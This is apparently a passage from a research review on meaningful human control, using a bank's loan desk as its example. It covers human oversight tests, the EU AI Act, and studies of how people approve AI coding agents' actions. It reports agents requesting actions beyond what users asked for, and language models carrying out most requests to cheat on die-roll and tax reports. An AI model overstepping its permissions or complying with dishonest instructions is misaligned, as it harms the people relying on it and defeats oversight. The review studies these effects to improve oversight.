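| Property | Requirement | Design feature | Pass-or-fail test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | The system never recommends refusal on an income figure that conflicts with the applicant's own | The software withholds its recommendation if the two figures differ by more than 10 per cent, and sends the file to the officer | Submit 50 invented applications with conflicting figures. Pass if none reaches the officer with a recommendation |
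| Shared representations | The officer knows what the system took the applicant's income to be | The screen shows the figure, the period it covers and the document it came from, and recalculates the score if she corrects it | Ask each officer which figure the system used in 20 test files. Pass if she is right in at least 18 |
| Ability and authority | The officer can spot a wrongly recommended refusal in the time she has, and stop it alone | Recommended refusals come with extra time and a button that holds the letter | Plant errors in 50 recommended refusals in the ordinary queue. Pass if officers stop at least 45 |
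| Links to responsible people | Every refusal leads back to named people who knew what they were answering for | A log records who set the threshold, who signed and what was on the screen. A line above the signature states what it covers | Draw 20 past refusals. Pass if an auditor can name the people behind each one, and each of them independently describes that decision as theirs |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat each property as a matter of degree and think the amount needed depends on the setting. They don't set thresholds like these, so the bank has to choose its own pass marks, and should do so before it sees any results. It should also be careful with small samples, because even if all 50 invented applications pass the first test, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. About 300 trials without a failure would bring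 that limit down to 1 per cent.

### Who can put a fault right

The four properties describe a system that works as it should. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) focuses more on who can make it work. It distinguishes proximal control, by people close to the system's operation, from distal control, by those who influence it from further away and over a longer time. The loan officer has proximal control, while the software supplier, the team that sets the risk threshold, the people who train officers and the financial regulator have distal control.

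Calvert lists nine principles. Tracking and tracing are two of them, and the distinction between proximal and distal control is another. The rest ask designers to consider the whole system and its surroundings, to involve a wide range of stakeholders, to define how person and machine share control, to provide backups, to evaluate systems as well as design them, and to keep improving both the machine and its users. He turns these into a process with five parts:

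1. Identify the parts of the system and how close each is to its operation.
2. List the people and machines with proximal control, and ask how they could learn to use it better.
3. List those with distal control, and ask how they could change the design.
4. Follow the chain of control from each person to the system, checking their knowledge, their ability and the backups.
5. Check how the system's behaviour meets human intentions.

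This exercise shows a need that the table of tests misses: the bank's loan desk needs a way to get officers' corrections to the software supplier, and someone who has to act on them. An officer who notices a misread payslip can correct that file, but only the supplier can stop the software from misreading the next one. Without a route to the supplier, officers could pass the planted-error test every month while the same fault kept coming back.

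The distinction also helps when people's reasons conflict. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes other researchers' rule that an automated car should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. The car would let its driver take the wheel if she felt like driving, but would take back control if she failed to slow down for an obstacle. Under the same rule, the bank's policy of confirming income before a refusal would override an officer's wish to clear her queue.

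Calvert's framework is weaker on tracking. He says tracking is harder to capture than tracing and leaves the system's technical design out of scope, so the human reasons still have to be defined and validated for each application. The work synthesizes earlier literature and illustrates the framework with healthcare, but does not test it on a working system. A bank could use the framework to list the people involved and the four properties to decide what to test.

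### Whether the concept is too vague to engineer

Many critics think meaningful human control is too vague to be useful in practice. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has called it subjective. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite critics who find it poorly defined, detached from real operations or lacking in concrete guidance for designers. If a bank whose officer checks documents and a bank whose officer just clicks through them can both claim to have meaningful human control, customers and regulators learn very little from the claim.

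Defenders reply that the breadth is deliberate. According to Kozlovski, the theory sets no fixed level of understanding because the level needed differs between settings. A driver may only need to know how the car usually behaves, while an engineer who certifies it needs to know much more. Calvert calls the breadth a strength because it lets one concept cover designers and regulators as well as operators.

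The reply succeeds if someone fills in the details. The tests in the table are exact enough to show when a requirement hasn't been met, although nobody could have deduced "45 out of 50" from the philosophy. The reply doesn't justify using the phrase "meaningful human control" by itself, because a contract or policy that promises such control without naming its tests creates almost no obligation.

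Kozlovski raises a problem that more precise wording would not solve. Sometimes the relevant reasons do not show that one option is better than another, or that the two are equally good. His examples include a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. The bank faces a similar choice when it sets its risk threshold. A stricter threshold refuses more people who would have repaid, and a looser one lends to more people who will end up in debt they can't manage. There may be no correct way to weigh these harms against each other. Even if a system tracked every relevant reason perfectly, someone would still need to choose, and the officer can't tell from the score on the screen that anyone did. The bank can at least record the threshold as a choice, along with who made it and why.

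Another objection, to the goal itself, comes from the engineer Missy Cummings, who has argued that people make mistakes when they work with automation, and that a machine that performs a task better than they do should be certified to do it. Calvert answers that certification is itself a form of distal human control, because the certifier becomes one of the people to whom the system's actions can be traced. This matters for a bank whose system is so accurate that its officer can contribute almost nothing. Tracing requires at least one suitable person, who could be the head of the team that tested and approved the model rather than the officer, provided that she understands the model's limits and accepts that she answers for its refusals.

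### Testing the properties on drivers

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, turned the properties into a questionnaire and tried it on 24 people in a driving simulator. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, participants overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The car kept a steady 50 kilometres an hour, so they controlled only the steering. Each person drove once without assistance and eight times with it, four times in each of two modes:

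- Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, and each could feel the other's force.
- Under traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough, then gave way completely. It began to take over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

On every assisted drive, the automation at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. George and colleagues had told participants that the system might make such mistakes and that they would have to intervene. After each drive, participants rated several statements from 1 to 10.

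| Property | Statements |
|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | None, because it was the same in both modes |
| Shared representations | The car understood my intentions. I understood the car's behaviour well enough. We were working towards the same goal |
| Ability and authority | I had sufficient control over the car |
| Links to responsible people | I felt responsible for the driving task |

Two further statements covered safety and trust. George and colleagues had predicted 15 relationships between the ratings and drivers' behavior, and the data confirmed one: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other on the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (β = −0.34, where β is the slope of the statistical relationship). The car was following a pre-recorded path, so it had no understanding of the drivers. They apparently judged how well it understood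 them by how little it resisted them.

George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted quickly to a failure to feel more in control, but longer reaction times were associated with feeling more in control (β = 0.24), and this relationship was also statistically significant. One possible explanation is that people who feel in control become complacent and react late. That doesn't fit well with the comparison between modes, where shared control had both faster reactions and higher control ratings. George and colleagues also suggest that a late correction has to be larger, which may make the driver more aware of having made it.

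The result could also be due to chance. At the usual significance level, 15 independent tests have about a 54 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive if none of the relationships is real. The finding on steering conflict (p = 0.001) survives a standard correction for multiple testing, but the one on reaction time (p = 0.014) does not.

Shared control gave drivers more time before a possible collision. In an exploratory comparison, they also felt more in control, understood the car better and had a stronger sense of working with it. They rated their responsibility relatively high in both modes. The ratings did not differ significantly, but there were too few participants to show that the modes were equal. George and colleagues think that telling people they were responsible may have been enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system limited what they could do.

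In written answers, drivers said they felt more responsible when they had to supervise or correct the car, or when they distrusted it. Some felt less responsible under traded control when they were physically disengaged from the wheel, and one felt less responsible under shared control when the wheel forced a move. A designer could easily misuse this, since a less reliable car would probably raise responsibility ratings.

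George and colleagues present the study as a trial of a method and do not claim general findings about drivers. Its main limitation is that drivers who felt in control may not have been. Participants were aged 23 to 36, came from one university's community and faced no real danger. The questionnaire used only a few statements to measure complex ideas, and the one on responsibility covered awareness but not whether anyone could trace an outcome back to a decision. It also covered only the driver, not others such as the car's designers and regulators.

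### What the EU AI Act requires of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), so the article applies to the loan desk. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's degree of autonomy and the context. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

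The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe stop.

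Article 14 of the Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, although Calvert describes the Act as mandating a human in the loop. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a loan desk, it requires that someone can oversee the system effectively, but sets no minimum time per file or share of errors that an overseer must catch. The bank's planted-error test would help show whether its oversight works.

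Most of the list corresponds to shared representations and to ability and authority. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not require overseers to know that they will answer for the outcome or to feel responsible for it, so a bank could comply fully with that article and still fail the last test in the table.

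These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for systems like the bank's in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says the change covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. In the meantime, the bank still can't ignore human intervention, because data-protection law already restricts purely automated decisions.

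### Being in control and feeling in control

In the driving study, the closest thing to a measure of actual control was how near the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. George and colleagues expected drivers who kept a larger margin to feel more in control, but found no evidence that they did. A process can therefore give people more or less control than they feel they have.

The loan desk could be designed in two ways. In the first, officers catch nearly all the planted errors and can hold any letter, but they never hear what happened to the applicants whose refusals they stopped, and they come to see themselves as a formality. In the second, officers adjust three sliders for an applicant's character, prospects and circumstances before they sign, but the software gives the sliders so little weight that they almost never change the result. The officers in the second design would probably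 report more control than those in the first, although they have much less.

The two desks need different changes. The first should show its officers what their interventions achieved, since people who believe they make no difference may stop looking for errors. The second should either let the sliders substantially affect the result or remove both the sliders and the officer's responsibility for the result. A survey of how much control officers feel they have would not reveal the problem at the second desk, and a test with planted errors would not reveal the one at the first.

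Drivers in the simulator felt more in control when they shared the steering, but not significantly more responsible. If people can feel responsible simply because someone told them they are, the officers at the second desk may blame themselves for refusals they had no real power to change.

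## Setting what the person does: options, timing and the power to overrule

Without changing how the score is calculated, the bank can decide which steps its officer performs, how many options she has, how much time she gets, whether she can overrule the system and how soon she sees the effect. Researchers have tested some of these design choices much more thoroughly than others. Many of the experiments measured people's sense of agency, which is only indirect evidence of how responsible they felt.

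### Which steps the person performs

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, handed a task over to a machine one step at a time. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, none of them an expert in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared on the route, their own had to change direction. This took three steps, which the person and the system shared in four different ways:

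| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Enters it with a scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | System | Person | Person |
| Third | System | System | Person |
| Highest | System | System | System |

After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated how long the delay had been. They did this nine times at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

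As the system took over each step, participants' estimates grew longer and their ratings fell. According to the theory of intentional binding, longer estimates indicate a weaker sense of agency, although researchers dispute how well binding measures it. At the second and third levels, participants pressed the same button and judged the same interval, but at the third they had done nothing beforehand. A loan officer may likewise feel that signing is less her own act if she had no part in reaching the decision.

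The experiment was small, and automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that varies from task to task, but they proposed this after seeing the result. The ratings have a different weakness, because everyone in the aircraft task went through all four levels of automation. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate them differently even if their sense of agency is the same.

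Other experiments have not found the same steady decline. Limerick and colleagues describe one by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Binding persisted with mild help but not with medium or high levels. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had people follow a moving target with a joystick. Their sense of agency rose with automation and began to fall only above 90 per cent automation. Better performance may explain the rise, since people tend to feel in control when they achieve what they intended. But the computer's help also improved performance in the mouse task, where agency fell much sooner, so better performance alone does not explain why the two results differ.

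Pressing a button can also involve more or less choice. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, designed a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. Players either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar and let the computer choose at random. The computer then said the direction aloud and the ghost moved. Whichever key players had used, binding occurred between the keypress and the spoken command but not between the command and the movement. In their explicit judgements, however, those who had chosen the direction mostly judged that they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly judged that they had not.

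An officer who releases a finished letter is more like a player who presses the space bar than one who chooses an arrow key, although unlike the space-bar player, she knows which way the decision will go. The game can't show how she would judge a bad result she had chosen herself, because players with a choice picked the winning direction more than 99 per cent of the time.

Having the officer write the letter herself may be a poor substitute for having her make the decision. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) describes a lawyer who rewrites all AI-generated communication "so I own it", but who felt less ownership of a court memorandum than of an automated filing system that they could not have managed without AI. This is one person's account, and ownership is not the same as responsibility.

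### How many options the person has

For *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues asked 274 people to oversee an autonomous delivery drone in ten short flight videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI had greyed out the least suitable actions, leaving four, two or one available.

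On the first nine flights, the AI never removed the correct action. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they had known less about what was coming. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions.

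Accuracy on the first nine flights followed the same pattern. It was higher with one action than with any other number, and did not differ significantly among the rest. In this study, safety improved only when participants also felt less responsible. The design itself produced this improvement, because the one remaining action was always correct and anyone who clicked it succeeded. Cutting six actions to two did not measurably improve accuracy, perhaps because participants could already tell that the removed actions were bad.

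Faas and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small decline in felt responsibility from six options to two. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on agency, describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest with the most alternatives, intermediate with a medium number and weakest with one. The two results are compatible if agency increases gradually with the number of options while people accept responsibility as soon as they have any real choice, but nobody in either experiment rated both agency and responsibility.

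Participants' earlier experience could also explain part of the difference. Those who had only one action had succeeded every time they clicked it, so the final crash was probably their first. Many of the others had already crashed drones through their own mistakes, which may have made them more willing to accept responsibility for the final crash.

It is unclear whether people who felt less responsible shifted responsibility to the AI. The abstract of *Don't blame me* states that judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between conditions, but the results report a significant effect for the AI, with a difference between the groups with one and six actions, and no significant effect for the developer. Designers would need to check the published data before relying on either version.

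The AI in the experiment was also unrealistically good, since it removed only wrong options. A real lending system will sometimes grey out the right one. The officer would then have only wrong options to choose from, and the bank could no longer infer anything about her control from her sense of responsibility.

### Choices that change nothing

A pseudo-choice is an option that cannot affect the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add such options to keep overseers feeling responsible, and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy rules such as the EU AI Act. They describe their own "reject all" button as a likely pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. Participants used it in less than 2 per cent of the 2,800 decisions (the results section lists 50 rejections and the discussion 44).

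They also interpret their results as showing that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. The final flight makes this doubtful, because nobody could have prevented that crash. Participants with two, four or six actions had no more control over it than those with one, yet they felt more responsible. These participants may have been thinking of earlier, avoidable crashes. If they weren't, the experiment shows that several useless options can produce the same feeling of responsibility as several useful ones.

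An interface can also increase people's sense of agency without giving them any options. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people felt more agency over an automated object when it responded to their actions in a way unrelated to the task. A lending screen that highlights a file or plays a sound whenever the officer clicks might have a similar effect, and the bank could easily mistake the officer's stronger sense of agency for better oversight.

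The bank can look for pseudo-choices in its process, such as sliders that barely affect the decision. It could rerun each of 100 past files with every option the officer might have selected and count how often the decision changes. The test also has to account for the officer's working conditions. A button that sends a file to a specialist can change the outcome, but it is a pseudo-choice in practice if the form takes 20 minutes and the officer has only four.

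### Whether the person can overrule the system

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to triage patients in a simulated pandemic. They had to send each patient to intensive care, to a general ward or home, and there were too few beds. Patients who waited too long got worse. After 16 patients alone, each professional worked with three computer agents in turn:

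- An adviser suggested a decision for each patient, and the professional made all the decisions.
- An allocating agent handled routine cases and passed morally difficult ones to the professional, who could change who handled whom.
- An autonomous agent made every decision using values the professional had set beforehand, and the professional could only watch.

On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" averaged 4.58 with the adviser and 4.16 with the allocating agent. This is weak evidence of a decline. Because of a technical fault, only six people used the allocating agent, so two or three of them answering one point lower would produce the gap. The agents also came in the same order for everyone, and van der Waa and colleagues intended the ratings only as a starting point for interviews.

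The interviews are more informative. All the professionals valued being able to overrule the allocating agent and said it added to their feeling of control, even though some left patients with the agent without reviewing its reasons. They were all uncomfortable that they could not overrule the autonomous agent, and they felt least responsible for patients when working with it. Only one professional preferred the autonomous agent, on condition that people could overrule it.

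Being able to intervene also made several professionals feel that they had to watch every patient, including those assigned to the allocating agent, because the agent could give away the last intensive-care bed while they were considering someone else. A loan officer who can stop any letter in a shared queue may feel the same pressure to monitor files that the bank meant the system to handle.

Setting values in advance did not make any of the professionals feel in control, although it affected who got which bed. The agent gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. Professionals could prioritise up to four characteristics, such as being in a certain age group or occupation, and the agent added a quarter of a point for each one the patient had and subtracted a quarter for each one the patient lacked. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care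 if there was a bed. If a professional had prioritised people under 60 and medical workers, a 40-year-old nurse with average symptoms would score 2.5 and qualify for intensive care, while a 70-year-old accountant with the same symptoms would score 1.5 and go to the ward.

The professionals therefore had influence they did not feel. A bank could create the same problem by asking its loan officers to help set the risk threshold, which might affect far more applicants than signing off on any single decision. It could reduce the problem by showing each officer which of today's decisions would have been different under the threshold she had argued against.

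People may also want a say in decisions they would have made the same way. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students generally rated an AI agent's work as successful but regretted that it had acted without their permission. They strongly preferred to approve important actions themselves. One student who had initiated sending a message still expected the agent to pause before completing this irreversible step.

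### How long the person has

None of these experiments directly compared short and long time limits, so they can't show how time pressure alone affects felt responsibility. But the triage study suggests that felt responsibility can stay high under pressure. With the adviser, all seven professionals rated their responsibility at one of the top two points on the scale, even though they found the work strenuous.

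Time pressure had a clearer effect on what the professionals read. The agents could explain how confident they were, which facts had influenced a decision and why they had chosen one option over another. The professionals seldom looked at these explanations, mainly because patients deteriorated in the time it took to read them. One said of the autonomous agent, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Several wanted pictures instead of text.

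Misplaced trust was another reason people didn't use the explanations. Some assumed that the adviser represented the opinions of other doctors, and one said this allowed him to disregard them. Van der Waa and colleagues had actually based the advice on the choices of ten people with no medical expertise. The explanations were meant to help people judge how far to trust the adviser, but people who already trusted it had little reason to open them.

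Afterwards, all the professionals considered the explanations useful. A bank that surveyed its officers about a new explanation screen could get equally positive answers even if nobody opened it, so it should also record how often officers open it. The most common reason for requesting an explanation was that the agent disagreed with the professional's own first decision. The bank could therefore show the screen only when an officer departs from the recommendation, and limit it to the one or two facts that most influenced the system. This would help only if the officer had already formed her own opinion.

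### How soon the person sees the effect

Wen and colleagues report that in many experiments people's agency ratings fell gradually as the delay between action and effect grew, even though people could still see that the action had caused the effect. This research mostly concerns very short delays, so it applies to how quickly the officer's screen responds and not to defaults months later.

The triage study comes closer to this kind of delay. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences of their input appeared much later, as with the values they had set before the task. But the autonomous agent also made every decision itself, and the professionals could not intervene, so any of these changes could have weakened those feelings. To isolate delay, researchers would need to keep the person's decisions and powers the same and vary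 only the timing of the results.

Van der Waa and colleagues propose that, when a delay is unavoidable, the agent explain the likely consequences of a person's input, for instance by simulating what it would do in response. A bank could estimate the probability of repayment with and without the officer's correction and show her both figures immediately. It would have to label them as estimates, because a confident forecast could make her feel responsible for an outcome that nobody can yet know.

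### Judging before seeing the system's answer

The bank could ask the officer to record her own decision before the recommendation appears. This may strengthen her sense of responsibility. In the aircraft task, people felt more agency when they had chosen the heading themselves, and in the ghost game they accepted that they had caused a movement when they had specified it. Recording her judgement first would give the officer a similar choice, provided that her judgement can affect the final decision.

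The evidence also suggests that people readily abandon their first judgement. In the triage study, the professionals treated the adviser's agreement as confirmation, but many changed their minds when it disagreed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found something similar with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or making purchases. Before supervising an agent through a simulated day, participants said whether it should take particular actions automatically, ask first or never take them. In one group, the agent later requested permission for 56 actions that participants had marked "never", and they approved 24.

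Neither study compared people who judged first with people who didn't, so neither shows whether the order changes how responsible they feel. An officer who abandons a correct first judgement might feel more responsible because she had already reached the right answer, or less responsible because the system's advice had changed her mind. The bank could find out by randomly assigning files to the two orders.

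Having the officer record her judgment before she sees the system's recommendation is useful however it affects her sense of responsibility. The bank could compare her initial judgment, the recommendation and her final decision to see whether she gives way more often when she is right or when she is wrong. It should also give her enough time to form a judgment, because otherwise she may enter a quick guess and wait for the system's answer.

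### Repeated approval requests

Software developers now give AI agents permission to edit files, run commands and access data, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Coding is therefore a good place to see what happens when a person's main task is to approve what a machine proposes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests.

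A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous one, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, showed each a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

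An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with the automated check. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and developers might be more careful with their own code. Even so, the test is a good model for the planted errors at the loan desk.

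People give more flattering accounts of their own behaviour. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third admitted becoming less careful over time. Most said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

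Some approval requests don't show people what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A developer who approves a routine-looking installation script may also be approving commands hidden inside it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for later testing, that people would review requests more closely if they could preview the effects.

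Letting people write rules in advance may not solve the problem. Yan compared three ways for 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for:

| Design | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model approves some actions and refers the rest | 53.9% | 46.1% |
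| Set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This felt cautious but only postponed the decisions, and they later approved most of the excess actions that came back to them. The approval rates are not strictly comparable, because people in the standing-rules group saw only the requests that their own rules had sent them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in blocking was reliable only between standing rules and approving every action. Participants reported high control in all three designs, with no reliable differences, so they could not tell from their sense of control that one design protected them less.

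Neither Yan nor Anthropic asked people how responsible they felt, so the effect of repeated requests on that feeling is unknown. Someone who approves 200 actions in a day may come to see their approval as a formality, or may feel responsible for all 200.

Giving people fewer, larger decisions may work better. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that its agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. Users may reject plans more often just because they can dislike a plan that is safe. But when they review a plan, they are deciding what should happen, while it is still easy to change course. The bank could similarly let officers decide how to investigate a doubtful file, such as which documents to verify, instead of asking them to confirm each check.

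Experience also changes how people supervise. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt agents more often, though The Decoder describes this increase as small. If an officer makes fewer manual checks over time, she could therefore have stopped paying attention or learned where to look. Testing whether she catches deliberately planted errors can show which explanation is right.

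### Direction and strength of the effects

The table separates effects on felt responsibility from effects on agency, control and attention, because a parameter can change one without the others.

| Parameter | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the person performs | Handing whole steps to the system lowers the sense of agency. Help within a step can raise or lower it | Moderate for agency, with conflicting results on how much help is too much. Little on responsibility |
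| Number of options | A single option lowers felt responsibility. Two, four and six give similar levels | Moderate: one preregistered experiment with 274 people and a simulated drone |
| Options that change nothing | May raise felt responsibility or agency without adding control | Weak and mostly indirect |
| Time allowed | Unknown for felt responsibility. Time pressure discourages people from reading explanations | Weak: interviews with seven professionals, and no comparison of time limits |
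| Power to overrule | Raises felt control and probably felt responsibility | Weak: the same seven professionals, who met the designs in a fixed order |
| Values set in advance | Give real influence but little feeling of control or responsibility | Weak: the same study, which did not isolate this feature |
| Delay before the effect appears | Longer delays lower the sense of agency | Moderate for very short delays, weak for anything longer |
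| Own judgement recorded first | Unknown for felt responsibility. People often abandon the first judgement | Indirect: no comparison of the two orders in the studies above |
| Frequent approval requests | Reduce scrutiny. Unknown for felt responsibility | Fairly strong for scrutiny: a test with 1,053 people, run for the company that makes the agent, and supporting surveys |

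## Setting how people instruct the system and how it presents itself

Instead of approving decisions one at a time, the loan officer could tell the system in advance how to treat a whole group of files. She could do this in four ways:

- With rules, she writes out what should happen in each case, such as "if the payslip and the stated income differ by more than 10 per cent, hold the file".
- With examples, she picks past decisions for the system to imitate.
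- With a goal, she moves a slider between "fewer defaults" and "more loans", and the system works out the rest.
- In ordinary language, she types a request such as "be careful with seasonal workers".

These methods differ in how plainly a loan officer has to state what she wants. If she uses rules and would rather not lend to seasonal workers, she has to write that down. With the slider, she may get the same result without mentioning seasonal workers, and perhaps without admitting to herself that she wanted it.

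### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people take advantage of such vagueness. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

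In study 1, 597 people in the United States were randomly assigned either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. The way they instructed the program was also randomly assigned. In study 2, which had 801 participants, people offered a program could still report the rolls themselves. About half of those offered the program used it, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and the study 2 figures for programs cover only these people.

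| Who reported | What the participant specified | Honest participants | 95% confidence interval, study 1 | 95% confidence interval, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Each number | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Program with rules | The number to report for each face of the die | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Program trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports: accurate, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
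| Program with a goal | One of seven settings on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

People did not pick dial settings at random, although doing so would also have looked like widespread cheating. Any setting short of "maximize accuracy" counted as cheating, so a random pick would have been honest one time in seven, or 14 per cent. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release on the research, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, compared with the one in six expected from random choice. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

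Cheating was more common than expected among participants who wrote rules for a program to report die rolls. About a quarter of them wrote dishonest rules, while only about 5 per cent of those who reported for themselves cheated. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly claim that the program misunderstood. Handing over the task seems to make lying easier even when the instructions are clear.

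Köbis and colleagues argue that honesty dropped further because vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. People dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, or having others see them that way, and a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. A follow-up experiment by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, complicates this account. The researchers told some participants which setting produced which behaviour. These participants read and understood the information but cheated just as much. However, replacing labels such as "maximize profit" with ones such as "maximize cheating" reduced cheating substantially.

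People did not become more honest when they knew what the program would do, which suggests they had not cheated because they could plead ignorance. The wording may matter more, since "profit" lets people describe lying in respectable terms. A bank's slider marked "prudent" at one end likewise lets an officer who wants to refuse people without good reason describe her refusals as prudent.

### Instructions in ordinary language

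The 390 people in study 3 wrote their own instructions for reporting the die rolls. Each wrote one set for another person and one for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The writers said they had asked for cheating in 25 per cent of the instructions, about the same as with rules and far less than with the dial.

People can be vague in ordinary language, but an empty text box doesn't give them a vague option to select. They have to find the words themselves, which may be why so few asked for sixes. Some of the wording was still ambiguous. Independent readers classified 40 per cent of the instructions as dishonest, mainly because they saw requests for partial cheating in 25 per cent of them, whereas the writers reported making such requests in 10 per cent.

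People did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to (p = 0.12), though this doesn't show that the requests were equal. Study 4 did find a small difference among the 695 people it analysed, who earned money from a sorting task and then had to declare it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 per cent.

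The agents' responses differed more. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing, while language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones, but they suggest that replacing a human assistant with a machine removes a check. If the officer tells a junior colleague to "keep defaults down, whatever it takes", the colleague may refuse or ask what she means, and either response makes her face what she has asked for.

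### Whether vague instructions lower felt responsibility

Because study 1 used random assignment, it shows that the way people instruct a machine can change how honestly they behave, but it doesn't show that they feel less responsible. That is an inference from the moral-cost explanation, and people can cheat while accepting full responsibility for the lie.

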